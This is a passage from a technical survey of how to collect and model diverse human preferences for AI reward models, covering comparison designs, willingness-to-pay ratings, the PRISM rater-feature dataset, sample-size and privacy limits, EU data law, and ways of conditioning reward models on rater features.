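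In this model, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but it doesn't show how much utility varies between raters. Suppose half the raters love formal answers, the other half hate them, and nobody cares about humour. Every comparison splits 50:50, as it would in a second population that is divided over humour and indifferent to formality. An egalitarian developer would want to avoid extremes of formality for the first population and extremes of humour for the second, but can't tell from the comparisons which population the raters come from.

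Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights, which is enough information for any welfare function. In the example, the developer could first offer a response that is more formal and slightly funnier than the alternative, then one that is more formal and slightly less funny. Raters who are divided over formality choose the more formal response both times or neither time, while raters who are divided over humour choose it exactly once. A single graded question, such as whether the rater strongly prefers one response, also works for almost any threshold of "strongly". Half of the first population, for instance, would strongly prefer a much more formal response, but nobody in the second would.

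These results require utilities to be linear in the embedding and the developer to be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. They also require every rater's weight vector to have the same length, so that no one cares more than anyone else overall. This last condition matters most for adding ratings across people, and it is why one comparison can identify the best average here but not in the example from Gölz and colleagues, where a minority has much more at stake. The graded question also works only if "strongly" marks the same utility gap for every rater.

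Ge and colleagues observe that preference datasets typically don't keep rater identifiers. Storing an anonymous identifier with each judgement is easy, and it lets a collector link each rater's answers even if the questions remain ordinary comparisons.

Another option is to show raters three responses and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-three choices can show which responses appeal to the same people, which pairwise choices cannot do. Suppose three responses are equally popular, so every pair splits 50:50. Each response wins a third of the three-way choices if opinions about them vary independently, but if two are near-copies that the same people like, the third wins about half.

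The proof assumes that utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution, with the overall shift and scale fixed by convention. Multiplying one rater's utilities by ten would not change which of three responses that rater picks, so any information about how strongly individual raters feel comes from the assumption of normality. A developer who doubts that assumption has no reason to trust this information.

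Asking raters the same question twice can also help explain a split vote. A 50:50 split may mean that raters have lasting disagreements, that they are answering at random, or that many consider the responses equally good and resent having to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations. Repeating the question to the same rater identifies lasting disagreement, because raters with firm opinions give matching answers, while those answering at random match only half the time. Letting raters abstain identifies those with no preference. They checked the theory only on synthetic data, and real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random answers look like firm opinions. Repeated questions also measure how consistent a preference is rather than how strong it is.

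### Rating scales, response times and comments

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative about the rater's values and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically would be natural and usable but uninformative. They also propose letting raters choose their own format, including imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9". This could improve participation, but it creates a risk for a feature-conditioned reward model. If older raters mostly wrote comments and younger raters mostly gave numbers, ψ could encode a difference between formats as if it were a difference between age groups.

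**Rating scales** are the most familiar way to collect numbers, but their points have no fixed size. Whitfill and Slocum object that a response scored 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as one scored 1 out of 5. Raters also use different parts of the scale, and some may exaggerate to move an average. Asking everyone to score a few identical responses helps reveal these habits, although a group that gives those responses low scores may be strict or may really dislike them. A coarser question, such as whether a preference is strong or weak, is easier for raters to answer, and many preference datasets already include one.

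**Response times** are easy to record. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a rater takes to answer can give information about strength of preference that the choice itself doesn't. But the time also depends on the length of the responses, reading speed and interruptions, so a developer would have to compare each rater with their own usual pace. A quick answer may also show only that the difference was easy to see. For example, raters can spot a spelling mistake faster than a subtle but dangerous medical error.

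**Written comments** let raters explain what matters to them, but a reward model needs numbers. The interpretation model φ that Conitzer and colleagues propose would do the conversion:

r = φ(x, Y, f_i, e, y).

Here x is the prompt, Y is the set of responses that the rater saw, f_i is the rater's features, e is the comment and y is the response to be rated. To build φ, the developer would fine-tune a pretrained language model to produce ratings consistent with the comment. The developer would then run φ on every response in Y, so one comment about four responses would yield four ratings. Finally, the developer would train ψ on these ratings to predict ratings without a comment.

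The hard part is finding numbers to train φ to score comments. If they come from a rating scale, φ will have that scale's faults. "Not bad" may be high praise from one kind of rater and faint praise from another, and φ could use f_i to correct for this. But it could also learn a stereotype and score identical comments differently without good reason. ψ would then reproduce the error as if it were a real difference between groups. A collector could test for this by asking some raters for both a comment and a rating, and checking whether φ's errors differ by group.

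### Asking raters what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum make the most developed case for collecting numerical feedback. Their main theorem is that no training algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred available model, however many comparisons it receives.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of the prompts. Two developers could agree on which model answers each prompt better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical comparison data, so an algorithm would select the same model for both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them. The argument also works with two people instead of two prompts. If each model is better for a different person, comparisons don't show who has more to gain.

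Their solution is to ask for willingness to pay, which economists use to measure how much people value goods. A rater states the largest amount w they would pay to replace the worse response y with the better response y'. Training then looks for scores whose differences match these amounts, by minimising the sum of

(r(x, y') − r(x, y) − w)².

They prove that this method selects the most preferred model if it uses amounts of money for every prompt and pair of responses, and if money measures utility accurately.

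Their five raters were undergraduates and experienced freelancers, and the responses came from Anthropic's dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, is public and contains more than 25,000 judgements. The raters reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis as evidence that real and hypothetical payments usually give similar results. For some of the data, raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of in money.

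A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than one trained on comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the amounts contain information that Bradley–Terry scores don't capture. This is plausible, but the comparison favours their method because only one model was trained to predict amounts. Part of the lower error could come from learning the typical size of an amount, without learning which improvements matter most.

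The more persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which raters stated which model they preferred. Each case involved two models that differed on only three prompts. Raters compared the responses to each prompt, gave amounts to show how strongly they preferred one, and then chose between the models as a whole. Whitfill and Slocum compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a cardinal version (CDPO) that uses the amounts. CDPO picked the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%.

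They also trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on simulated preferences. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. However, CDPO used the exact reward differences, without the noise in human answers, so this result shows how useful perfect cardinal feedback would be.

Training the same model on CardinalPrefs itself gave smaller improvements:

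| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response chosen | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response chosen, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response chosen, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

An AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged importance and separated substance from style. The pattern fits the theory, because CDPO does better where more is at stake and worse on style. But most of the accuracy figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the table has no error bars. The results also changed greatly with the setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. At one value, accuracy weighted by willingness to pay was 75.6% for CDPO and 47.2% for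 DPO. At another, it was 28.2% and 22.8%. CDPO was ahead both times, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

None of these experiments combines the preferences of different people, because Whitfill and Slocum treat raters as instruments for measuring the developer's preference. They paid bonuses to raters who agreed with others. This makes sense for that purpose, but it would be a mistake in a study of disagreement because it rewards raters for guessing the common answer. Agreement was about 67% on a small separate set of shared items. In the training data, no two raters judged the same item, so the amounts they gave can't be compared directly.

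### Dividing by each rater's standard deviation

Some people name larger amounts than others for everything, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all scores by one positive constant does not change the preference between models.

That theorem covers a single constant applied to all the data. Dividing each rater's amounts by a different number changes how much the raters count relative to one another. Suppose the first rater's amounts have a standard deviation of $10 and the second's have one of $2. On one prompt, the first would pay $10 to get A instead of B, and the second would pay $4 to get B instead of A. The raw amounts favour A by $6. Dividing each amount by its rater's standard deviation gives 1 for A and 2 for B, which favours B.

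Like any rescaling of one person's ratings, this change is right if the first rater merely states larger hypothetical dollar amounts for equally strong preferences, and wrong if that rater really has more at stake. Whitfill and Slocum can reasonably assume the first explanation because all their raters are supposed to be measuring the same thing. A developer who combines different people's interests can't assume this, so dividing by the standard deviation amounts to deciding that everyone's preferences should vary equally widely. A feature-conditioned reward model trained on the results could still learn which topics matter most to each kind of rater, but not that one kind has more at stake overall.

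The standard deviation also depends on which items a rater received. If one rater judges mostly medical answers and another judges mostly spelling, the first will name larger and more varied amounts. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation then brings the medical amounts closer to the spelling amounts, which hides the differences in importance that the amounts were collected to show. Giving each rater a large number of randomly chosen items largely prevents this.

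### Money as a common scale

The utilitarian mean requires a common unit, which dollars could provide if an extra dollar were always worth the same amount of utility. Whitfill and Slocum make this assumption, called quasi-linearity in money. It is harmless for small sums and a single developer, but hard to defend across people with different incomes, because a dollar usually matters more to someone who has less money.

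Economists often assume instead that utility rises with the logarithm of income. Giving up a small amount w then lowers the utility of a person with income m by about w/m. Someone with an income of $20,000 who would pay $2 for a better answer therefore values it as much as someone with an income of $200,000 who would pay $20. If the developer adds the raw amounts, the richer person counts ten times as much for the same benefit. This would also affect ψ. If income, or a related feature such as country, were among the inputs, the reward model would learn to assign more value to improvements for richer groups.

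Dividing by the standard deviation removes this tenfold advantage, along with any real difference in stakes. If the logarithmic assumption is right, dividing by income removes only the income effect, but the developer must ask raters what they earn. Asking for minutes of waiting instead of dollars avoids the question of income, but free time is also worth more to some people than to others.

Whitfill and Slocum mention two alternatives for future work. One is to infer ratings from choices between lotteries. If a rater is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, then B lies 30% of the way from C to A on that rater's scale. These choices would provide the kind of utilities Harsanyi's theorem uses, but each rater's scale would still have its own unit. The other is to give every rater the same fixed budget to divide among improvements.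 With 100 tokens each, rich and poor raters would have equal total influence, and someone who spent 60 tokens on accurate medical advice would have only 40 left for everything else. The developer would still have to justify giving equal budgets to people who may have very unequal amounts at stake.

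## Choosing which rater features to collect, and what collecting them costs

A developer must also decide what to ask raters about themselves. In his post for Interconnects, Lambert reasoned that his sign-in form shouldn't take much work to add, because a person already labels every item of RLHF data. The form is cheap because a rater can fill it in within minutes. Finding enough raters who give each answer to its questions costs far more, and the developer must then protect people who have disclosed a great deal about themselves.

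### How PRISM collected rater features

The best-documented attempt to collect rater features is PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The task took 70 minutes on average. The budget for paying raters was £14,850, or £9.90 each, excluding staff time, software and the AI systems.

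Each rater first filled in a questionnaire with five parts:

- how familiar they were with AI language models and how they used them
- written instructions for how an AI system should behave
- scores for the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity
- a short written description of their values and what mattered to them
- demographics, including age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence

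The raters then talked to AI systems, choosing their own subjects. Up to four systems answered each opening message, and the rater scored every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater didn't see. The dataset contains 68,371 scored responses, and an anonymous identifier links each one to its rater's profile.

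Kirk and colleagues matched their samples in the United States (386 people) and the United Kingdom (341 people) to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 31 smaller studies elsewhere. PRISM covers a far broader range of raters than earlier datasets. In Anthropic's dataset, for example, 28 raters, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback.

Even so, the supply of workers limited who could take part. Prolific had 36,205 eligible workers in the United States but only 32 for PRISM's Asian study. All 6,584 of its eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. In the final dataset, 94% of raters in the "Middle East" group come from Israel, so a reward model that takes region as an input would mostly learn what Israelis prefer and apply it to the whole region. Across all regions, about 65% of raters are white, 59% have a university degree, and almost all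 the text is in English.

### What each kind of feature can do

The feature-conditioned reward model ψ uses rater features to predict ratings. The developer also needs these features to describe the stakeholder population, most of whose members never rated anything. Some features suit only one of these uses.

| Feature | What it reveals | Cost | Known for people who never rated? |
|---|---|---|---|
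| Demographics | Average differences between broad groups | A few quick questions, some of them legally sensitive | Often, from a census |
| Attitudes | Opinions close to the judgement itself | A few more questions | Only from a separate survey |
| Written values | What the rater thinks is important | Several minutes, and text that is hard to anonymise | Only if they write a statement |
| Past ratings | The rater's actual tastes | Many judgements per person | No |
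| Bare identifier | Which judgements came from the same person | Almost nothing | No |

The last column shows much of the appeal of demographics. Census offices publish how many people of each age, gender and ethnicity live in a country, but they don't count how many people hold a given attitude, such as wanting AI systems to be creative. Collecting raters' attitudes can therefore improve ψ's predictions, but it doesn't help the developer represent the public unless someone pays for a survey of how common those attitudes are.

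Attitude questions also need to draw different answers from different raters. PRISM's raters scored the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little variation, so these scores do little to distinguish one rater from another. Opinions varied much more on whether an AI system should reflect the rater's own values (mean 54, standard deviation 26). But even a question that draws varied answers may not predict raters' ratings. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what raters called important in the questionnaire and the qualities they gave as reasons for choosing a response.

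Identifiers and past ratings suit personalisation, but they can't represent members of the public who haven't rated anything. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM raters to try a language model that had learned a separate set of numbers for each of them from their earlier preferences. The model uses one generic set for anyone outside the training data.

Lambert suggested that users could instead enter their own features when they use the system. This avoids guessing, but it adapts the system to one person at a time. A developer who wants one collective rating still needs data on everyone else's features.

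### Why detailed profiles run out of people

Suppose a developer sorts raters into 5 age bands, 3 genders, 6 ethnicities, 4 education levels and 5 regions. This gives

5 × 3 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 1,800 cells,

which is more than the number of people in PRISM. At least 300 cells would be empty even if no two raters fell into the same one. Kirk and colleagues ran into the same problem with only age, gender and ethnicity. When they tried to match a sample of 300 to the census, one cell called for 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 at all.

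One rater per cell would be far too few anyway. To estimate the share p of a group that prefers response A to response B, within a margin m and with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

raters. This number is highest when p is 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is then about 96. Filling all 1,800 cells to that standard would take 172,800 people and cost £1.7 million at PRISM's rate. Comparing groups is harder still, because with 96 raters in each of two groups, the margin on the difference between them is 14 points.

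The same formula shows which PRISM groups are large enough to study on their own:

| Group in PRISM | People | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 122 | 9 |
| Aged 65 or over | 106 | 10 |
| Muslim | 31 | 18 |
| Non-binary | 21 | 21 |
| Middle Eastern or Arab | 14 | 26 |
| Indigenous | 8 | 35 |

The margins in the table are optimistic because they are calculated as if everyone in a group answered the same question and crowdworkers were typical of their group. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged similar material. In one cluster of matching prompts that Kirk and colleagues found, 14 people, half of them religious, asked whether God exists.

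*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that every demographic filter added to recruitment shrinks the pool of participants and raises cost and collection time, and that going even modestly beyond two genders can make large-scale collection infeasible. Researchers who work with existing data have to limit how specific their profiles are. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), for example, combines at most two attributes at a time because narrower profiles have less data.

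ψ doesn't need a full sample in every cell, because it can learn about age from one set of raters and about region from another. If each feature simply adds its own effect, there are only 18 differences from a baseline group to estimate. But this assumes that age makes the same difference in every region. Allowing the effect of each feature to depend on each of the others raises the number to 145, which would be hard to estimate from 1,500 people with such small minorities.

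### Three questions in place of a long questionnaire

The sparsity problem gives developers a reason to ask less. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tested how much they could leave out. They predicted how offensive individual American raters would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. This is a different task from scoring an AI system's answers, but their model took the same kind of inputs as ψ: a text and a description of the rater. Training it with different descriptions gave these average errors:

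| Information about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identifier only | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey of online habits and opinions | 0.79 |
| Race, opinion on toxic posts, and social media use | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey | 0.69 |

Answers to three questions did as well as the full set of demographics, which also covered sexual orientation, religion and politics, among other things, but not as well as the demographics and survey combined. Two of the three are harmless questions about life online, so a developer could drop most of the intrusive questions with little loss in performance. The third is about race, which is among the most sensitive facts a developer can ask for.

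Models that used only gender, education or political leaning had errors of about 1.0, worse than the model with no rater information. A useless feature should leave the error roughly unchanged, so part of the variation probably comes from the training process, which is a reason for caution about small differences. The test also used a small language model from 2019, and the best three questions for offensive comments may not be the best for medical advice.

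The identifiers did badly because the model read every input as text, and an arbitrary number has no meaning as text. Fleisig and colleagues report that Gordon and colleagues' 2022 system reached an error of 0.61 on the same data with identifiers and demographics, compared with 0.81 with demographics alone. An identifier can therefore be one of the most informative features to record, if the model can use it.

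In some tasks, the usual demographics may not matter much. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters on how someone should act in everyday situations. The share of raters who chose the action that showed a given trait was consistent across age, gender and nationality. These shares are averages over many situations, so they could hide differences between groups that cancel out from one situation to another. The result still gives developers a reason to run a pilot before paying for a detailed profile of every rater.

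### Spending the rating budget across groups

After choosing the features, the developer spends the remaining money on ratings. Language models can supply cheap ratings for absent groups, but they are least reliable for the groups that are hardest to recruit. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* reports that telling a model to judge as a member of a given group helped the groups the model already matched best and harmed the rest. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to combine cheap AI ratings with a small number of human ones.

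Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, collect more human ratings from the demographic groups for which a language model's ratings are least accurate. They first collect a few human ratings at random and use them to train a second model that predicts the language model's error from a rater's demographics. They then collect more human ratings in batches, favouring groups with high predicted errors, and update the predictions after each batch. Because this over-represents some groups, they weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a rating that was twice as likely to be collected counts half as much.

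They tested the method on existing ratings of emails and Reddit comments, using GPT-5.2 for the AI ratings in their main results. The language model did worst for people aged 50 and over. The table compares random selection with the targeted method, with errors in percentage points:

| Task | Selection | Human ratings from people aged 50+ | Error for people aged 50+ | Average error across age groups |
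|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Random | 9.2 | 13.63 | 6.35 |
| Politeness | Targeted | 12.2 | 11.23 | 7.10 |
| Offensiveness | Random | 21.6 | 5.64 | 3.86 |
| Offensiveness | Targeted | 25.8 | 5.24 | 6.04 |

The older group gained in both tasks, but the average across age groups got worse. The trade-off looks reasonable for politeness. For offensiveness, the older group gained 0.4 points while the average worsened by 2.2 points, which is hard to defend unless that group has a very strong claim to priority. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were so few ratings.

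How to divide the budget is therefore a question about welfare, much like the choice of W. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat it as one. They score how well the training data represent person i with a number U_i, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A human answer counts as having no error. The value of asking person i one more question is then roughly

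(expected error removed) × w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

The weight w_i lets the developer favour a chosen group, and ρ corresponds to 1 − ε in the isoelastic family of welfare functions. At ρ = 1, an improvement counts the same for everyone. At ρ = −5, which they used in their main experiments, an improvement for someone with U_i = 0.6 counts 2.7 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.8. They also prove that maximising the average can leave one group below its acceptable minimum even when the budget is large enough to bring every group up to its minimum.

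With ρ = −5 and double weight for a target group, using human answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in average predictive performance between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels. But the people in those training experiments were synthetic, and the "human" answers came from the dataset. Real raters drop out, contradict themselves and cost more in some groups than in others. The method also requires a profile of every person before it starts, so it reduces the cost of collecting ratings but not features.

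### Refusals, wrong answers and categories that don't travel

PRISM's raters could answer "Prefer not to say" to any demographic question. The dataset has one missing answer for age and four for gender, but 59 for religion and 86 for ethnicity. Some of those 86 people did answer, but in words the researchers couldn't classify. People are unlikely to refuse at random. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a seriously persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves to a researcher. A check of how a reward model treats different groups may then miss the raters who most need it.

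Other raters give answers that are wrong or out of date. Prolific admitted people to PRISM only if their stored profiles listed the same country of birth and residence, yet 179 of the 1,500 participants named two different countries in the questionnaire. Such errors make groups look more alike. In the earlier example, 80% of younger raters and 40% of older raters prefer response A. If the two groups were equally large and one in ten people in each were recorded in the wrong group, the shares would appear to be 76% and 44%, and the measured gap would be 32 points instead of 40.

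Sorting raters into categories causes problems even when everyone answers honestly. Because no list of ethnic groups works worldwide, Kirk and colleagues let raters describe their ethnicity in their own words and received 264 different answers. They first used GPT-4 Turbo to sort the answers, and it classified people who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked every case by hand. For some analyses they still had to use a broad "Other" group that put Indigenous people together with Middle Eastern and Arab people. ψ can learn a preference for such a group, but that preference doesn't describe any actual community.

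Religion raises a similar difficulty because some people belong to a religion culturally without believing in it. PRISM counts them as members. A developer who wants to know how believers judge an answer about prayer would need to ask raters a different question.

### Re-identification and consent

A detailed profile can identify a rater even after names are removed. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, more than 91% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to only one rater, so anyone who knew a rater's answers could usually find that rater's judgements too. With only the three questions they chose, each possible combination of answers had 31 raters on average. The number varied widely between combinations, so some would still identify a single rater, but a shorter questionnaire gives raters more protection.

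PRISM carries the same risk, and its conversations cover subjects such as abortion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships. Only 14 of its raters live in Latvia, so someone who knew that an acquaintance there had taken part might be able to find them from just their age band and religion. Kirk and colleagues used software to search what raters wrote, checked all 167 flagged texts by hand and found no personal details. They also forbid users of the data to identify anyone, but acknowledge that the risk remains.

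Raters consented to the public release of their answers and could withdraw them within 14 days. For the follow-up study, the researchers asked returning raters for new consent to link the two sets of answers. They also promised to remove a person's data on request after publication, but they can't recall copies already downloaded. A developer who promises deletion should therefore consider carefully whether to publish individual profiles.

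### The law on sensitive data

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of special categories of personal data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent to a specified purpose and scientific research with legal safeguards. Age, gender and education are outside Article 9 but are still personal data as long as someone can link them to a person. A question about ethnicity clearly falls under the article, and a written statement of "core beliefs", which PRISM participants were asked to write, probably does too.

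The EU's AI Act has a separate permission for work on bias. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the permission to a new Article 4a. It now covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January to keep the "strictly necessary" test, and the final law restored the stricter standard, according to Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

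The conditions are demanding. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that synthetic or anonymised data must be insufficient for the purpose, and that the developer must limit reuse of the data, secure them to a high standard and delete them once the bias has been corrected. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), EU data protection law continues to apply alongside the AI Act. The text exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research from the Act, but not from the GDPR.

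Article 4a suits a developer who uses ethnicity for a limited time to check whether ψ predicts worse for some groups. It is a poor fit for a reward model that takes ethnicity as a permanent input, because it allows the data to be used only to address bias and requires its deletion afterwards. The developer of such a model would probably need explicit consent from raters and from any users who later enter their own details.

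### Measuring unequal treatment without profiling people

The strongest reason to record sensitive features is that developers can't see unequal treatment without them. Using PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had random samples of 100 American raters choose one AI system for everybody. Samples of only white raters appeared to choose systems that suited the population better on average than representative samples did. But those choices left non-white people worse off, which a developer who hadn't recorded ethnicity would have missed.

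The same records allow profiling. In the example with equally large younger and older groups, someone who chooses A has a 67% probability of being young. If they choose A in three independent comparisons of this kind, the probability rises to 89%. A developer could use ψ in this way to guess the age, religion or politics of users who never disclosed them. The danger remains without the questionnaire, because anyone who has learned elsewhere how ratings relate to these traits can infer much of the same information from ratings linked by an identifier.

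In the follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that raters viewed systems more favourably when they used raters' stated preferences and judgements than when they inferred preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. This is a reason to use attitudes rather than demographics as inputs to ψ. The case for collecting sensitive features is much stronger for measuring unequal treatment than for building them permanently into the reward model, because measurement requires them only for a sample of raters and for a limited time.

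### Collecting the least that serves the purpose

A developer can keep the questionnaire short by working in this order:

1. Write down which decision each feature will inform. If nobody can name a use for marital status, leave it out.
2. Find out what is known about the stakeholder population, and use the same categories where possible. Try the wording in each country before fixing it.
3. Run a pilot in which a few hundred consenting raters answer all the candidate questions and judge the same items. Give each rater an anonymous identifier.
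4. Add features to the model one at a time, starting with the least sensitive. Keep a feature only if it reduces the error for new raters by more than the error varies between repeated training runs, then delete the pilot answers that served no purpose.
5. Merge categories until each has about 100 raters and several people share every stored combination. If merging would hide a group whose treatment is in doubt, recruit more of its members instead.
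6. Store any sensitive answers that are needed only for checking bias in a separate file, with explicit consent, restricted access and a deletion date. Don't give them to ψ.
7. Set a minimum number of human ratings for every group, and spend the rest of the budget where the predictions are worst.

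## Building rater features into the reward model

Once the developer has ratings and profiles, they can train ψ. The main decision is where to feed the profile into the model, because in some of the obvious places it has no effect on which response scores higher.

### Why a feature must interact with the response

If rater i chose response y_c over y_r, the conditioned loss is

Loss = −ln σ(ψ(x, f_i, y_c) − ψ(x, f_i, y_r)).

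This is the pooled loss with the rater's features as an added input to both scores. For numerical ratings, the developer can instead minimise (s_i − ψ(x, f_i, y))², where s_i is rater i's rating.

The earlier example of the two age groups shows how much a feature can help. A pooled model predicts a 60% chance that any rater prefers A, so its average loss is 0.67 and it predicts a rater's choice correctly 60% of the time. A model that takes each rater's age as an input can predict 80% for younger raters and 40% for older ones, which lowers the average loss to 0.59 and raises accuracy to 70%. No model that uses only age can do better on this pair, because the remaining disagreement is within the age groups.

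A badly built model gains nothing at all. Suppose ψ is the sum of a score for the response and an adjustment for the rater:

ψ(x, f, y) = g(x, y) + h(x, f).

The predicted preference between A and B depends on the difference between their scores. The term h cancels, leaving g(x, A) − g(x, B), so both age groups get the pooled gap of 0.41 again. This happens even if h describes something real, such as older raters giving higher marks to everything. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same point about a term that depends only on the prompt.

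To fit both groups, ψ needs a term that combines the feature with the response. With f = 1 for younger raters and f = 0 for older ones, the developer could use

ψ(x, f, y) = g(x, y) + f·k(x, y).

The gap in g is then −0.41, which is the older raters' preference. Adding the gap in k, about 1.8, gives the younger raters' preference, 1.39.

If rater features only multiply a shared score, as in ψ = a(f)·g(x, y) with a(f) positive, groups can differ in how strongly they prefer response A but not in whether they prefer it. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), for example, predicted each PRISM rater's scores by multiplying a shared reward model's score by a slope for that rater and adding an offset. This reduced the error in the predicted ratings by 8.58% (7.46% with offsets alone), but the share of comparisons predicted correctly stayed at 68.34%. A developer who looks only at rating error could easily mistake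 better knowledge of how raters use the scale for better knowledge of what they like.

Comparisons provide no information about the cancelled term h, so its value after training is arbitrary. This doesn't matter under the utilitarian mean, but under maximin it can determine which group counts as the worst off.

### Features written into the prompt

The simplest design is to describe the rater in words, for example as a retired nurse in Spain who likes short answers, and put the description before the prompt. Most reward models are language models, so the same network processes the description, prompt and response and can combine them in complicated ways. The developer adds no new components and trains with the conditioned loss. The description can include values expressed in words and leave out missing information, and the model needs only a description to score responses for a rater who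 wasn't in the training data.

Some researchers skip the training and prompt a language model instead. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a template that gives the model a PRISM profile, a question and two answers, with instructions to choose the answer that user would prefer without considering which is better in general. This simulates choices with little effort, but the result depends on associations the model learned in its earlier training, and these may be stereotypes.

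*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) tests prompting, with and without training, on five sets of ratings. These cover the safety of chatbot conversations, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the toxicity of social media posts, and how well doctors communicated with cancer patients. Without training, LLaMA-3.3-70B (an open language model) played the part of each rater. On three of the five datasets, it beat a rule that always predicts the dataset's average rating. It did worse on politeness (an average error of 0.93 against 0.85) and on doctors' communication (1.02 against 0.87). The three successes don't show that the rater descriptions helped, because the rule uses neither the text nor any information about the rater.

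They also trained a smaller LLaMA model on texts and descriptions together. It did best of all their models on chatbot safety, where demographics had little to do with the ratings. It made poor use of demographics on politeness, offensiveness and doctors' communication, where they mattered more. On doctors' communication, it did worse than a method whose only inputs are the identities of the rater and the item. So although rater features are easy to write into the prompt, the model may not use them well.

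### Feature embeddings joined to the text embedding

A second design represents each category, such as "aged 65 or over", by an embedding, a short list of numbers that the model learns during training. It joins this embedding to the embedding of the text and passes the combined list through further layers. These layers are essential because a single linear layer would output a weighted sum of the text numbers plus a weighted sum of the rater numbers. That is g + h again, so the rater features would have no effect on any comparison.

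The best-known example, *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022), predates today's reward models. It adapts a method that websites use to recommend films and products. Its network takes one embedding each for the comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater. A "cross network" multiplies parts of this input, which can produce terms such as "older rater × profanity", and an ordinary deep network captures less regular patterns. Each embedding in the recommender part has 32 numbers, so the embeddings for the 17,280 individual raters have about 550,000 numbers in total.

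The training data, which Fleisig and colleagues also used, contained 107,620 comments with five toxicity ratings each. A pooled model's average error on new comments was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for a model with group features and 0.61 for one that also had the rater's identity. The improvement was largest for groups where the pooled model's error had been highest. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters, compared with a fall from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

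Group features produced less than a third of the total improvement, and only that part is available for someone who has never rated anything. Even the 0.81 may be optimistic for new raters, because the test held out comments rather than raters.

To reach a decision, a developer specifies a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset, averages each jury's predicted ratings and reports the median jury's result. On 550 sets of ten real raters, the predicted averages were off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model. Errors about individual raters partly cancel in an average, but not if the model is wrong about a whole group in the same direction.

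### Expert sub-networks chosen by demographics

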